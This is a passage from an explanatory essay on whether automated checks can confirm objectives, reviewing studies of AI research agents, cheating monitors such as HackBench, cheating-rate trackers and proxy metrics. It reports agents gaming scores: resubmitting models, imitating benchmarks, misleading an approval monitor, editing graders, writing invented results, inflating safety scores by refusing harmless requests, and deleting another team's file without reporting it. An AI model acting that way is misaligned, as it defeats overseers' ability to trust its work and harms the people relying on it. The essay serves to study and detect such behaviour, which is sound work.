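An agent's admission is therefore better evidence than its denial, and ten near-identical submissions in the log are better evidence than either. The five runs across the three tasks, all with Claude models, are enough to show that these failures happen but too few to estimate how often.

### Ten alignment failures and a stricter score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put more work into making a score that was hard for agents to game. Each team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to train a small open model to show less of one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team worked for up to 48 hours.

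For each benchmark, the server computed how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. For two benchmarks, that is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one and 0.1 on the other scores 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

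The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw a test question. Before any training, a language-model monitor read each method's code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model.

#### Choosing the benchmarks

The researchers also screened out benchmarks that seemed likely to be uninformative. The untrained model had to score below 0.9, to leave room for improvement, and above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean the model can't do the task at all. A benchmark also needed at least 25 samples that the server could grade separately.

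That last minimum is lenient. For a model with a true score of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way with 25 samples and about 7 points with 200, which is roughly the average number of samples in the benchmarks they chose.

Software can apply all three numerical rules without any information about what a benchmark measures. To check what each benchmark measured, people read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right and that the benchmark was not a near-copy of another in the set. They also checked that the responses showed the intended failure, because a model that misunderstands the instructions can look deceptive. A benchmark full of such misunderstandings could easily pass all three rules.

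#### Results on tests the agents had not seen

For each of the ten failures, the researchers held out one benchmark that the agents never saw and received no scores from. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. Unlike Wen and colleagues' 0.97, these results are truly held out.

The researchers picked the leading method with the best held-out score for two further tests. Its gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Nobody had selected methods by their Petri results, so this is the cleaner test, though it still relies on an LLM judge.

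Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the online version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes what happened when a team had only one. The failure to be fixed was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were trying to improve. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second.

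Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with harmful requests. Their winning methods' scores changed by 0.03 or less on average on the benchmarks they had not worked on. The agents had also found that a model looks safer if it refuses more. The researchers had added a check that rejected a method if its model refused too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless requests, and the check required 58%.

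Refusing more also raised the score when it covered ten failures at once. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.61. The highest-scoring method reached 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too often. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the score.

#### What the top of the leaderboard was worth

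If a score is a good proxy for safety, methods that rank higher on the leaderboard should produce safer models. Chen and colleagues tested this for two failures by auditing methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The table gives the Petri ratings, where lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
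| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement that the winner did, and the winner did no better on deception. The bottom method had a positive score, but it made the model more deceptive than it had been before training.

This looks like the flattening that Gao and colleagues saw when they optimised chatbots against reward models, and some of it may be because the top-scoring method got there partly by chance. But the evidence comes from only four methods for each of two failures, and Chen and colleagues point out that the gains may have continued too slowly for an experiment of this size to detect.

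#### Thirty-nine flagged methods

After each run, a language model read the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and a second model reviewed anything suspicious in full. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories.

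Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result. But these are only the cases the language models caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### A capability check that missed large losses

Training that removes one failure can damage a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. For each score they computed a 95% interval, a range built to contain the true score in about 95% of such tests. They rejected a method only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

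All ten reported methods passed but made the model worse at following instructions. For five of them, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which a user might well notice.

Such methods passed because a test of only 200 prompts gives wide confidence intervals. If the untrained model follows 60% of the prompts correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 53.2% to 66.8%. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so its score has to fall by about 14 points before the two intervals stop overlapping.

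| Score after training | Drop | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 48.1% to 61.9% | Passes |
| 50% | 10 points | 43.1% to 56.9% | Passes |
| 48% | 12 points | 41.1% to 54.9% | Passes |
| 46% | 14 points | 39.1% to 52.9% | Fails |

The intervals separate after a drop of a little over 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points for their benchmarks, and it is somewhat lower for models with higher starting scores. They accept that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

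They could have caught smaller losses with the same data by using the usual statistical test, which checks whether the difference between two scores is larger than chance would explain. Because the errors in the two scores partly cancel, the test would detect a drop of about 10 points from a baseline of 60%.

A test that compares the models prompt by prompt can do better still. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the untrained one gets right, and gets 10 right that the untrained one fails, a drop of 10 points. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would come up about once in 450 tries.

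The ten results are also stronger evidence together than separately. If training had no effect on instruction following, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. A check that flags a drop only when the confidence intervals don't overlap would need about 1,500 prompts to detect a drop of five points.

The check could not detect any loss smaller than its threshold. This matters more when methods are optimised for a score, because a method can give up ten points of instruction following for a better safety score without penalty. There is no evidence that the agents planned this, but a search for high scores favours such methods.

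Something similar happened with the refusal check in a run on a 72-billion-parameter model. A method passed if the lower end of its interval was at or below 1.005, and the winner's was 1.004.

### How well software detects gaming

Language models did most of the checking for gaming in these studies. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe HackBench, a benchmark they built at Meta to measure how much gaming language models miss. It contains 169 records of agents doing AI research, and the agent games its score in every one. The records cover 13 research tasks, one of which is based on Wen and colleagues' problem.

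In 41 of the records, the agent gamed the score itself. Agents rarely cheated in early trials when the instructions forbade it, so the researchers made the other 128 records artificially. They had a language model insert cheating commands into real records and adjust the later output to match. In one example, an agent writes a file of invented results. In another, it changes the grading program to count only the best of several attempts.

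The monitor, also a language model, reads the whole record and lists the commands that it thinks are cheating. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. *Precision* is the share of the listed commands that really are cheating, and *recall* is the share of the cheating commands that the monitor listed. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

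If a record contains one cheating command and the monitor lists it along with two legitimate ones, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 169 records, as percentages.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
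| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Even the best monitor on HackBench missed, on average, more than a quarter of the cheating commands in a record. Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed the suspicious cases in Chen and colleagues' study, missed almost half. But Chen and colleagues needed to know only whether an agent had cheated, while HackBench tests whether a monitor can identify the exact commands. A monitor that lists the command next to the right one gets no credit, though it would still show a person where to look.

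In other respects, HackBench may make monitors look better than they are. Another language model picked the candidates for the 41 natural cases, so any cheating it missed never entered the benchmark. The benchmark also has no records of honest runs, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor wrongly flags one as cheating.

When cheating is rare, false accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 39 of 1,601 methods involve cheating, and a monitor catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 27 cheating methods and 78 honest ones, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A second, more careful review is essential in that case, like the one in Chen and colleagues' study.

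#### When the score looks the same either way

Li and colleagues also asked an agent to build a benchmark that other models would find hard. An agent can succeed at this by writing impossible tasks, so an LLM judge checked each version for these and other faults, such as wrong answers. One version had the lowest solver score of its run so far, 47.4 out of 100, but the judge rejected it as infeasible.

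The review also helped when scores were perfect. When an agent worked without human guidance, a model scored 100 on each of the first three versions it produced. A leaked answer key and an easy test both produce a perfect score. Only the review distinguished these versions, finding faults under all five of its headings in the first and under two in the third.

Human input still made a large difference. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, the same model scored 84.4 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence goal and 43.5 when the person supplied detailed instructions and source material. The judge was the same model that built the benchmarks and tried to solve them, so it may have had the same blind spots in all three roles.

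#### Planted opportunities and cheating rates

Researchers can avoid relying on a monitor's judgement by planting an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places a shortcut in a known location and records whether the agent uses it, so every recorded case is genuine. But the method doesn't detect other ways of cheating, so the cheating rates it reports are lower bounds. Such a test would have missed every exploit in Wen and colleagues' study, because nobody had thought of them beforehand.

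The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

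GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so the rate can differ greatly between models from the same company.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, but smaller gaps are less meaningful. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others gets a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The leading models' rates are also close to zero, which leaves little room for the tracker to show differences among them or their successors.

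The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ranked in the same order on CheatBench, which includes planted opportunities to cheat, but Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often there as on the other test. The order can help a company choose an agent, but neither test gives a good estimate of how often the agent would cheat in the company's own work.

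## Whether an automated check can confirm an objective

An automated check compares an output with a criterion. To check the criterion itself, a program needs a further criterion, which would also need checking. For example, HackBench tests how well language models detect cheating by research agents, and another language model helped choose its test cases. A developer could write a program to check those choices, but that program would need its own standard of what counts as cheating.

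The company that wants an invoice program could automate every step in a long chain of this kind, but confirming the result would still depend on human judgement or an outcome in the world. The company could check the program's output against an answer key, check the key against one that another program produced, and have a third program settle any disagreements. If all three programs misread a handwritten 7 as a 1, the company would find out only when someone looked at the original invoice or a supplier complained about the payment.

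Robotics has real chains like this. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring a robot's behaviour. In one project, a *world model* (a network that predicts how a scene will change) generated videos of robots at work. People rated some of the videos for whether the robot succeeded and whether the video was faithful, and the developers trained another model to reproduce those ratings on far more videos than people could watch. Generated video replaced the real robot, human ratings replaced an outcome that nobody observed, and a model's ratings then replaced the human ones. Researchers almost always test such scores against people's judgements, but Wan and colleagues note that they report those people's error rates much less often.

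The chain of checks ends with people because the question is what they want, not because they make few mistakes. A camera and a program could probably measure the attic ceiling more accurately than the customer who ordered the bookcase. But no measurement of the attic would show that the customer wants the bookcase there, which is the only reason the ceiling height matters.

### Sound and complete tests

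Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives exact terms for how a test can match a goal. A test is *sound* if every output that passes it meets the goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes it. The table applies these terms to tests of an invoice program whose goal is to read every invoice correctly.

| Test | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every program | Yes | No |
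| Accept every program | No | Yes |
| Require correct answers on ten sample invoices | No | Yes |
| Require the same ten answers and fewer than 50 lines of code | No | No |
| Require correct answers on every possible invoice | Yes | Yes |

The test that rejects everything is sound only because nothing passes it, which is another case of vacuous truth. The ten-invoice test is unsound because program A passes it with a copied list. Raising the pass mark can only shrink the set of outputs that pass, so it never makes a sound test unsound. But it may not make an unsound test sound, since program A already has full marks.

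Sunehag also relates a test's pass rate to the rate of real success:

pass rate − success rate = share of false passes − share of false fails

Suppose 60% of outputs pass a test, but 15% of all outputs pass without meeting the goal and 5% meet the goal but fail the test. Then only 50% meet the goal (60 − 15 + 5). If the test is sound, no output passes without meeting the goal, so at least as many outputs meet the goal as pass.

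False passes matter most when they take little computing to produce. If copying ten answers takes an hour of computing and building a program that reads invoices takes a hundred, a search for the passing program that takes the least computing to produce will return the copied list. More generally, the ways of passing a test that take the least work all miss the goal if and only if passing takes less work than both passing and meeting the goal.

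A test is sound if everything that passes it meets the goal. Proving this requires a description of the goal, or at least of a condition that guarantees it, but the company turned to a test because it had no such description. A proof checker can confirm that everything that passes the test meets a written specification, which is useful when running the test takes less work than checking the specification directly. Someone would still have to show that whatever meets the specification also meets the goal.

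### Objectives that agree on every case examined

People who can't describe a goal can often give examples of it. Suppose the company's accountant labels four invoices "pay" or "hold", and a programmer proposes two rules that might explain the labels. The amount rule holds any invoice of £1,000 or more. The supplier rule holds any invoice from a new supplier.

| Invoice | Accountant's label | Amount rule | Supplier rule |
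|---|---|---|---|
| £80, known supplier | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| £450, known supplier | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| £2,300, new supplier | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| £7,000, new supplier | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| £3,100, known supplier | None yet | Hold | Pay |
| £60, new supplier | None yet | Pay | Hold |

Both rules fit all four labels. They would also fit a thousand more labels if every large invoice came from a new supplier and every small one from a known supplier. But they give opposite answers on the last two invoices.

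Researchers call this *underdetermination*. Suppose each invoice has 20 yes-or-no features. There are then 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a rule assigns "pay" or "hold" to each. After the accountant has labelled a million different combinations, 48,576 remain unlabelled. A rule could assign either answer to each of these, so 2^48,576 rules still fit all the accountant's labels.

Most of those rules are absurd, and a preference for simple rules would exclude the absurd ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to infer what a person wants from their actions. They separate the person's *reward*, which represents those wants, from the *planner*, the process that turns the wants into actions, including mistaken ones.

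Suppose Ana eats cake every day. She may like cake and choose well, or dislike cake and reliably choose what she dislikes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching Ana for longer would not help, since this is true even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

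Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest program that describes its reward and planner. By this measure, three trivial explanations are close to the simplest possible. Ana may want nothing and act as she does anyway, she may want only to do exactly what she does, or she may want to avoid what she does and always fail. Reversing both the reward and the planner also barely changes the program's length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish Ana's goals from their opposites.

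They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the trivial ones, and their main support is how complicated human biases are. If the sensible explanation were the shortest way to reproduce Ana's behaviour, a search for short programs might find it. Physics also allows trivial explanations, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and physicists have not given up on simplicity. But people need something different from an explanation of Ana's behaviour. All the explanations predict it equally well, but someone who wants to help her has to know which part is the goal and which is the mistake, because the reversed explanation would lead them to do the opposite of what she wants.

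Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and cannot get these from observation alone. People must share some such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later mathematical study of inferring rewards from behaviour, reports that adding prior knowledge about the true reward leaves its analysis largely unchanged.

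A practical response is to learn the link between behaviour and goals from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a model on behaviour paired with known rewards. It could then infer rewards from new behaviour, including badly executed robot movements. With enough data, the method approaches the best accuracy the evidence allows, if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. The argument still applies, because someone has to supply the true rewards for those examples.

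#### A known goal and an unknown choice

Knowing a system's objective and past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that picks whichever of two treatments it predicts will work better on average. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works, and a hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure.

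At least two models of the disease fit all the past data on treatments, blood pressure and outcomes. Call them model M and model N. Their equations give these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model M | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model N | 80% | 40% |

A system that has learned model M will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one that has learned model N will choose A. No record of past choices shows which model a system has learned. The data do narrow the possible range of B's predicted advantage over A, from between −100 and +100 points to between −40 and +80. In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out a choice.

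### One failure against many passes

If the accountant says to pay the £3,100 invoice from the known supplier, the amount rule is wrong, however many earlier invoices it handled correctly. The answer fits the supplier rule but doesn't confirm it, because a rule that holds all invoices from new suppliers and any invoice above £50,000 would also fit every answer so far. One counterexample is enough to refute an objective, but passed checks can confirm it only if they cover every possible case.

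The refutation is only as reliable as the verdict it relies on. The accountant, for example, may have clicked the wrong button. In the VerusEval study, some of the reference specifications were wrong while the models' versions were right.

Passing a check is still useful evidence, because if the supplier rule agrees with the accountant on a large random sample of the company's invoices, it probably disagrees on very few similar ones. That is enough for many purposes. The reasoning no longer holds when the mix of invoices changes, for instance because suppliers learn the rule and start invoicing through companies the accountant already knows.

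Software can also save the accountant time by searching for invoices on which the surviving rules give different results, as the amount and supplier rules do for the £3,100 invoice. The accountant still has to decide these cases, but one answer about that invoice is more useful here than a thousand labels for small invoices from known suppliers.

### Research that people cannot reliably judge

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers work that people judge badly. In the paper's terms, a task is *crisp* if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard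 to write down a rule for it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks of this hard kind. The most important is deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers cannot give the system a chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much those results imply about the system in use.

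They contrast this with research on making systems more capable, where developers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and adjust. The many faulty benchmarks suggest the contrast is less sharp. But a company that releases a disappointing programming model will hear about it from users and can fix the next version, while one that releases a dangerous system may have no chance to correct the mistake.

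#### Why the remaining errors may be systematic

Review removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they tend to miss. Suppose a body of research contains 80 errors that reviewers catch nine times in ten and 20 that they catch one time in ten. Review leaves 8 of the easy errors and 18 of the difficult ones. The total falls from 100 to 26, but the share of difficult errors rises from 20% to 69%. A second review by similar people would find few of the remaining difficult errors.

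Human research goes through the same filter, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for AI research because developers train models on human approval, which rewards work whose errors reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If agents start to design their own metrics, a flaw in one could affect all later work that optimises for it.

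Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if people wrongly treat them as independent. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in five if they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and some of these may go unnoticed.

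One remedy is to train agents on easier tasks that people can judge, and to rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. But measuring directly whether it has carried over requires judging the harder task. Another remedy is to break a hard task into easier parts. Some parts will still need judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true of alignment research.

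Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but do not measure how many errors survive review. Some research agents have produced methods that worked on tests the agents had never seen, so automated research can yield real results. It is still unclear how to tell sound results from unsound ones when no such test exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this with tasks that only experts can mark, or with finished research too recent to be in a model's training data.

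### Independent predictions

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave them a way to build confidence in a test without a perfect criterion to compare it with. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the unobservable quality it is meant to measure. To assess it, researchers write down how that quality should relate to other qualities and to things they can observe, then check whether test scores fit the pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of relationships a *nomological network*, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

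The company could do the same with its invoice test. If the scores reflect an ability to read invoices, a program's score should fall when the company blurs the scans and stay the same when it reorders the invoices. Programs with higher scores should also need fewer corrections from the company's bookkeepers. Program A's score would not fall on blurred scans, because the program copies its answers.

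Several successful predictions can make a rival explanation implausible. If the rival gives each of five predictions an even chance and the predictions are independent, five successes raise the odds against it by a factor of 32. Five versions of the same prediction would raise them by much less. The successes would not help exclude a rival that makes the same five predictions, so underdetermination remains, though with fewer serious candidates.

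Software can run all these tests, but it needs outside facts, such as the bookkeepers' corrections, and a theory of what reading an invoice involves, which in this case people supply. When a prediction fails, someone also has to decide whether the test, the theory or the experiment was at fault. All this takes a lot of work, and few psychologists do it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

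### Waiting for the real outcome

Sometimes the real outcome arrives, but too late for everyday decisions. Companies that run online experiments can then test a proxy on old experiments whose outcomes they know. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe software they built at Meta for this purpose. The published figures are approximate because the researchers altered them to protect confidential data.

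A team at Meta needed at least 60 days to measure how changes to its products affected revenue after allowing for customers who never pay, so it built a model to predict the effect immediately. In 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had the same sign 23 times. Random guessing would do at least that well only about once in 6,000 tries. The predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.82).

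The model's predictions for individual cases were poor, but much of that error averaged out across an experiment. A proxy that is almost useless for one decision can therefore be good for another. Even for whole experiments, the predicted size of an effect was often far off. When the researchers left out one comparison at a time and predicted it from the rest, the average error was about twice the typical standard error. The team decided to use the proxy to judge whether a change helps or hurts, but not by how much. It now supports about 300 experiments a year.

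In a second case, a team at Meta rejected all three proxies it had considered for estimating how many accounts on a messaging platform were run by scammers. The team could compare the proxies with expert reviews of about 42,000 accounts, most of which came from a queue of suspicious ones. Experts judged 31.9% of the accounts in the raw sample to be scams, but the estimate fell to 3.0% after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts. One proxy had agreed closely with the experts on the raw sample, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams. The other two caught 31.6% and 30.1%.

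The usual correction for a biased proxy would not have solved this. It subtracts the proxy's average error on a labelled sample from its estimate for everyone, which works only if the sample resembles the population. For the proxy that had looked best, the correction lowered the estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted expert figure of 3.0%. That figure is also uncertain, because the reweighting relied heavily on a small number of accounts. Darmon and colleagues add that no later adjustment can fix a proxy that fails to rank cases correctly, so such a proxy needs replacing.

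A proxy that passes such a test may still fail once people start designing for it. Schultzberg describes this problem at the music service Spotify in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. The goal there is often *retention*, the share of users who keep using the service. A listener who "likes" a song probably intends to return to it, so likes are a reasonable early sign of retention. A team can also raise likes by making the button bigger or adding an animation, but the link between likes and retention came from people who liked songs without a nudge. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term measure barely moved.

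Spotify therefore often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after an experiment so that it can compare measures such as six-week retention. Schultzberg also recommends using several dissimilar proxies, since a change that inflates one is less likely to inflate them all.

These checks are ultimately settled by facts about payments and returning users, which is a great advantage, whereas the scam study relied on expert reviews. In each case, though, someone had to decide that this was the outcome that mattered. Even if Spotify measured retention perfectly, it would still have to ask whether users are glad they stayed. Waiting also requires that the company can tolerate being wrong in the meantime, and Bowkis and colleagues think this condition fails for dangerous AI systems.

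### Scorers that played no part in training

When no real outcome is available, a developer can ask whether other scorers see the same improvement. Wan and colleagues propose a simple measure for robots. The developer scores an early and a late version of the system with the scorer used in training, then scores the same two versions with a panel of scorers that the system never trained against. The share of the gain that transfers is

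panel gain / training gain.

| Rise in training score | Rise in panel score | Ratio | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | All of the gain |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | A quarter of the gain |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | No gain |
| 20 | −4 | −0.2 | A decline |

The ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small. If the training score rises by 1 point, and the panel score also rises by 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points, the ratio could be anything from −1 to 3. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both gains alongside the ratio. The two scores also need comparable units. If the panel's scale is half as wide as the training scorer's, a completely real gain will give a ratio of 0.5.

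A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the panel and the training scorer have different weaknesses. If both reward a robot for hiding a cup from the camera instead of putting it away, the panel will confirm a gain that isn't real. The panel also stops being independent once a developer uses its scores to choose between versions. Wan and colleagues report that an experiment on language models found gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and that the gap widened as training continued. They found no comparable measurement for robots.

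Someone also has to check that the panel is reliable, usually by comparing its scores with human labels. The result may not hold for new material. In one project that Wan and colleagues describe, a single scorer's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and video from a world model. The ratio therefore estimates how much of a gain the panel detects, and human labels are needed to establish how reliable that detection is.

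### Evaluators that change with the system

A fixed test also becomes less useful as systems improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the evaluators that score them also improve. In their account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that searches with a fixed evaluator stalled once the agents were strong enough, because every candidate looked about the same.

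The system replaces its evaluator only at set checkpoints, because scores from a continuously changing evaluator would be impossible to compare. At each checkpoint, the current evaluator and possible replacements judge a fixed set of real examples with known answers, called the anchor. A replacement takes over only if it is very likely to be more accurate on the anchor. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores so that they no longer affect the ranking of agents.

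In one experiment, the agents wrote scientific papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers decided which to accept. On average, the reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from an agent developed under a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from one developed under changing evaluators with a similar amount of computing. One reviewer came from the new system, but without it the average still rises from 25.7% to 42.0%. However, the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the new agent's papers and another accepting 81%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the papers improved by the reviewers' standards than that they were good.

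The system can also use an evaluator's past mistakes to improve the next one. AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. A reviewer that rejected everything would have earned that reward but done badly on the anchor.

The anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting, but the system still depends on people or outside facts to supply the known answers. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor ties the evaluation to what those answers can already measure. If some of the answers are wrong, the system may reject an evaluator that judges those examples correctly, because it will score lower on the anchor than one that repeats the mistakes.
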